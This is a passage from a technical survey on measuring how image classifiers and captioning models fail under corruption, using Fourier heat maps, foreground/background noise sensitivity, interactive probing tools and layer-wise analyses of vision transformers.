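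Position error maps work for any classifier, including those without a usable attention map. Gu and colleagues measured overall fooling rates for several other architectures but did not map their errors by position. Mixer, which processes patches without attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4% with one adversarial patch, close to ResNet50's 30.6%.

### Errors by spatial frequency

We can also sort errors by the fineness of the damage. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad stripes (low frequencies) to very fine ones (high frequencies). Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, add one pattern at a time to an image $X$:

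$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave pattern, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to one. The number $v$ sets its strength, $r$ is a random sign, and each colour channel gets its own perturbation. A Fourier heat map plots the resulting error rate at position $(i,j)$. Error rates for the broadest stripes appear at the centre, and those for finer stripes appear further out.

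For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used $v = 15.7$, which changes a typical pixel in a 224 by 224 image by about 7% of the brightness range. They tested a square of 63 by 63 frequencies on the whole validation set. Opposite points in the square represent the same pattern, so the test takes about 2,000 runs per photograph. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns reduced its accuracy to below 30%.

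Training with added Gaussian noise made the network more robust to fine patterns but less robust to the broadest ones. AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations during training, gave robustness over a wider range of low and middle frequencies. The accuracy of the three versions of ResNet-50 on ordinary corruptions fits these maps:

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Frosted glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
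|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 45% | 42% | 57% | 44% |
| With Gaussian noise | 74% | 70% | 52% | 47% | 36% |
| With AutoAugment | 77% | 58% | 51% | 65% | 57% |

Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the broad patterns in an image, while noise and many kinds of blur have more of their effect on the fine ones. A Fourier heat map can therefore suggest which corruptions a network will handle badly.

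The prediction can also fail. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with "fog noise", random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on images with the densest real fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog noise doesn't reproduce how the frequencies line up to form a bank of fog. Yin and colleagues suspect a further reason: natural images contain mostly low frequencies, so a network can't learn to ignore them as easily as high ones.

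The method needs only predictions, so we can compare a ResNet with a DeiT directly if we use the same patterns at the same strength. *A Fourier Perspective* covers only CNNs. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) includes similar maps for multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, and finds that they mostly lack the sensitive spots of CNNs. Its maps have high frequencies at the centre, where Yin and colleagues' maps have low frequencies, so a bright centre has the opposite meaning.

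A single gradient can also give a model's sensitivity to all frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) shows that the Fourier transform of the input gradient gives the derivative along every wave pattern, so one backward pass replaces the 2,000 runs. The results again depend on the data set, training method and architecture. However, where a score has levelled off, the derivative can be near zero even for a frequency that would change the label at a visible strength.

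We can learn little about partial damage from Fourier heat maps, because each wave covers the whole image. We could restrict a wave to one region, but a small region can't fit a full cycle of a broad wave. A 16-pixel patch holds one full cycle of a wave that repeats 14 times across the image. Inside the patch, a much broader wave would look like a change of brightness or gradual shading, so the centre of the heat map, where the broadest waves are plotted, would lose its meaning.

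### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Neither of these plots shows whether the damage lies on the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), measure this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlines of the objects. They add Gaussian noise to the object in one copy of a photograph and to the background in another. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with a noisy object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar{a}$ the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

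$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap that is possible at that average accuracy. With an average of 80%, for example, the two accuracies can be at most 100% and 60%, which is a gap of 40 points. RFS lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background. Three invented networks illustrate how it behaves:

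| Network | Accuracy with noisy background | Accuracy with noisy object | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| C | 98% | 94% | 0.50 |

A and B have the same 20-point gap but different RFS values. C has the same RFS as A with a gap of only 4 points, so RFS depends on only a few errors when the noise is weak. A network that makes no errors with noisy backgrounds gets an RFS of 1 even if noise on the object causes only one error. RFS should therefore appear next to the two accuracies.

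Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 12% to 82% of the brightness range, and ten random patterns for each photograph at each level. As the noise became stronger, RFS rose in transformers but stayed mostly stable in ResNets. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets.

They suggest that transformers adapt how they distribute attention across regions to the level of corruption. This would fit the idea that DeiT ignores damaged patches, but the experiment measured accuracy, not attention. RFS can also rise in a network that relies on the object at every noise level. Suppose weak noise leaves the accuracy at 98% with a noisy background and 97% with a noisy object, which gives an RFS of 0.2. If strong noise destroys the content it covers and the accuracies fall to 90% and 50%, RFS rises to 0.67, even though the network still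 relies on the same regions.

RFS depends on training as well as architecture. DeiTs had a much lower RFS than ViTs trained on a larger data set, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all. Increasing a ViT's patch size from 16 to 32 pixels also lowered its RFS. A comparison of one ResNet with one transformer could therefore reflect any of these differences. All networks had a new final layer for the ten classes, so the results describe their features, not their original 1,000-class predictions.

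The study compared RFS with Grad-CAM. The average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar across networks, although the networks' RFS values differed greatly. Someone who looked only at the heatmaps would have missed these differences. However, the two methods measure different things, since background noise can lower a network's accuracy even when its heatmap lies on the object.

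RFS applies to any classifier if someone has outlined the objects. A version for single photographs uses the probability of the true class instead of the accuracy. If this probability is 0.30 with a noisy background and 0.80 with a noisy object, the value is −0.5/0.9, or about −0.56, so background noise harms this prediction more than object noise does.

The two copies differ in how much of the image is corrupted, because objects and backgrounds differ in size. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same total amount of noise in each region and got similar results. They did not vary the share of the object or background that was noisy. Doing so would be easy and would show how much of the object can be noisy before a network's accuracy falls.

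### Interactive tools for trying out damage

The measures so far require a hypothesis about what kind of damage matters, and interactive tools can help to find one. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web application that shows how a CNN responds as the user changes a 3D scene. The scene contains a dog or a vehicle, and the user can rotate it, blur or replace the background, remove its texture, filter out frequencies or add an adversarial attack. The tool displays the five highest-scoring classes and the activation maps of selected neurons, and updates them immediately for most changes.

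Perturber can compare two versions of the CNN Inception-V1 side by side. When the user removes a dog's texture, the ordinary network predicts a piggy bank, while an adversarially trained version still predicts a Siberian husky. The user can also compare neurons one by one, because the adversarially trained network started with the ordinary network's weights and a given neuron usually keeps a similar role. A ResNet and a DeiT have no such matching neurons, so we could compare their predictions in the same scene, but not their activation maps.

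Five machine learning researchers tried the tool, and two of them noticed that the adversarially trained network was very sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues then tested this on ResNet50 using photographs with backgrounds chosen to mislead a classifier. The ordinary network classified 22.3% of them correctly and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Adversarially trained networks are often less accurate on clean photographs too, which may explain part of the gap. But Moayeri and colleagues found the same dependence using noise instead of new backgrounds, which makes the finding more convincing.

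This is a sensible way to use such a tool, because a rendered dog is only one example, and someone who tries enough settings will eventually find a striking failure. That failure becomes evidence about the network only after a test on many images not used in the search.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed *VisMoDAl*, a tool for vision-language models, which process images and text together. They demonstrated it with BLIP-2, which writes captions for photographs. The user chooses one of 16 corruptions and one of five severities, and the tool plots how well the captions match descriptions written by people. It also splits each caption into objects, attributes such as colour, and relations such as "in front of", and calculates an error rate for each.

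This breakdown can show what kind of mistake a corruption causes. With snow at severity 4, the error rate for relations rose from 57.9% to 72.4%, and the model mentioned relations in more captions. For one indoor photograph, it described snow falling from the ceiling. Overall caption quality partly recovered at severity 5, so higher severity does not always mean worse performance.

The tool's "attention-shifting rate" has a misleading name. It compares correct details that only the model mentioned with details that only the human description contained. For relations under snow, it fell from 17.2% to 13.1%. The rate is calculated from captions, not attention weights, so it can't show where in the image the model attended.

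Wang and colleagues also used the tool to choose 132 images for additional training on snow. On 1,000 test images, this raised BLEU-1, a score for matching words, from 0.693 to 0.710. Training on 132 randomly chosen images raised it to 0.707, so most of the gain did not depend on the selection. The case studies involved two experts, one of them a co-author. All corruptions covered the whole image. The approach should work for captioning models of any architecture, but not for classifiers, because they don't produce a sentence to break down.

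### Following damage through the layers

Error plots show that two networks fail differently, but not where inside the network the difference arises. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare clean and corrupted images layer by layer in the original ViT-B/16 and in versions they fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images. "Adversarial" in the title refers to these corruptions, not to deliberate attacks.

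Fine-tuning on one type of corruption improved accuracy on that type. The original network was correct on 64.9% of new blurred images, and the versions trained on increasingly strong blur reached 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. With 1,000 test images, the improvement over the original is clear, but the last two versions are too close to rank. Training on blur hardly changed accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise hardly changed it on blurred ones.

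The first internal measure is attention entropy, which shows how widely a token spreads its attention. For one attention head and a token $i$ with weights $A_{ij}$, it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

Gao and colleagues average this entropy over all heads and tokens in a layer. The entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if a token attends equally to four patches, 0.94 if the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and zero if all the attention is on one patch.

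Entropy doesn't depend on which patch receives the attention. If the weight of 0.7 moves from the dog's head to a patch of frost, the entropy is still 0.94, so entropy can't be used to test whether a transformer ignores damaged patches. In the study, the difference in entropy between clean and corrupted images changed sign from the early to the later layers. The study's two interpretations of the sign conflict, so it is unclear whether corruption first concentrates the attention or spreads it out.

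The second measure tracks the prediction through the layers. Gao and colleagues use the logit lens, which passes the class token after each layer directly to the final classifier. On strongly corrupted images, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned networks than in the original, and the effect was larger for blur than for noise. This suggests that fine-tuning helps the network recognise damaged images in fewer layers.

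However, the final classifier was trained only on the last layer's output, so an earlier layer may already contain the right information in a form that this classifier can't use. In addition, the average includes only images for which the correct class ranks first at some layer. If a fine-tuned network recognises more of the difficult images, its average covers a different set, so a fair comparison has to use only images that meet this condition in every network.

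For the third measure, Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last layer. A sparse autoencoder represents each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the features of corresponding patches in the clean and corrupted images. The distribution of similarities was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning on strong blur, even though accuracy had risen by about ten percentage points.

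They conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamental changes in what the network represents. That is plausible, but similar distributions are weak evidence for it. Two networks can have the same average similarity between clean and blurred patches and use different features to represent them. A small change in a few features could also correct many labels.

Some of these measures do not transfer to other architectures. Attention entropy has no counterpart in a ResNet. The logit lens applies the final classifier to intermediate vectors, but the early layers of a ResNet have fewer channels than its last one, so each would need a newly trained classifier. We can train a sparse autoencoder on any network, but the features it finds in a ResNet will not match those it finds in a ViT.

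A simpler measure works for both. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues calculate how far a layer's output moves when they add a wave pattern to the image:

$$\|z_h(X) - z_h(\tilde{X})\|$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of layer $h$. The size of these outputs varies between networks, so we should divide the distance by the typical distance between two unrelated photographs in the same layer. A value near zero means the damage hardly changes the layer's output, and a value near one means the damaged photograph is about as far from its clean version as two unrelated photographs are from each other.

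Gao and colleagues studied one ViT and corrupted whole images, so their results can't show what happens to intact patches next to damaged ones. To measure this, we could corrupt half of the patches and calculate the distance separately for intact and damaged positions in each layer of a DeiT and a matched ResNet. If the intact positions stay close to their clean values in the DeiT but not in the ResNet, damage spreads less in the DeiT. To test whether this protects the prediction, we could restore the clean values at the intact positions and check whether the model predicts the correct label again.
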